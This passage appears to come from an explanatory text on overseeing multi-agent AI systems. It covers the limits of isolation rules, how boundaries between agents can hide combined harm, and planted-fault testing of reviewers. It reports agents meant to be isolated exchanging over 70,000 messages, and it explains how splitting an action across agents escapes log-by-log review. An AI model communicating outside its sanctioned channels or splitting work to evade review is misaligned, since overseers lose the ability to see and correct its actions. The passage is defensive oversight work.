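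The design is still useful to an overseer, because a rule in the software is easier to check than an agent's willingness to follow instructions. But the rule covers only the channels its designer thought of. During the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Anyone who counts agents' votes or reports as independent should test whether the agents can reach one another, and keep testing while the agents work.

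### Looking across the boundaries

Clear boundaries between parts make faults easier to trace. In the tree of book summaries, a reader who doubts a statement in the final summary can follow it down to the original passage. An overseer can also limit the damage one agent can do, or replace that agent without rebuilding the rest of the system.

The same boundaries can hide harm caused by a combination of individually harmless actions. Suppose one agent copies customer records into a temporary folder, and another publishes everything in that folder on a website. Each agent follows its instructions, and an overseer who reads one log at a time will find nothing wrong. If a single agent did both jobs, its log would be longer and harder to read, but it would show the whole sequence. Errors can also grow as they pass between agents.

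Overseers can reduce this risk by checking some work as a whole. Wu and colleagues discovered how much their summaries lost on the way up the tree only because some people had read the books. If a full check takes 50 times as much work as a check by parts, adding a full check for every fiftieth book would double the total work. The extra work may be worthwhile because it also gives an estimate of how many errors the checks by parts miss.

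A full check is sometimes too dangerous because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, nobody can safely give an advanced AI system the chance to cause serious harm just to see whether it does. Developers can instead plant known faults in a simulated system, some inside components and some that arise only when components interact. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 faults inside components but only 10 of 50 that arise from interactions, the developer knows that the part-by-part checks are weak at finding interaction faults. The planted faults will include only the kinds that people have thought of, so even catching all of them would leave some risk.
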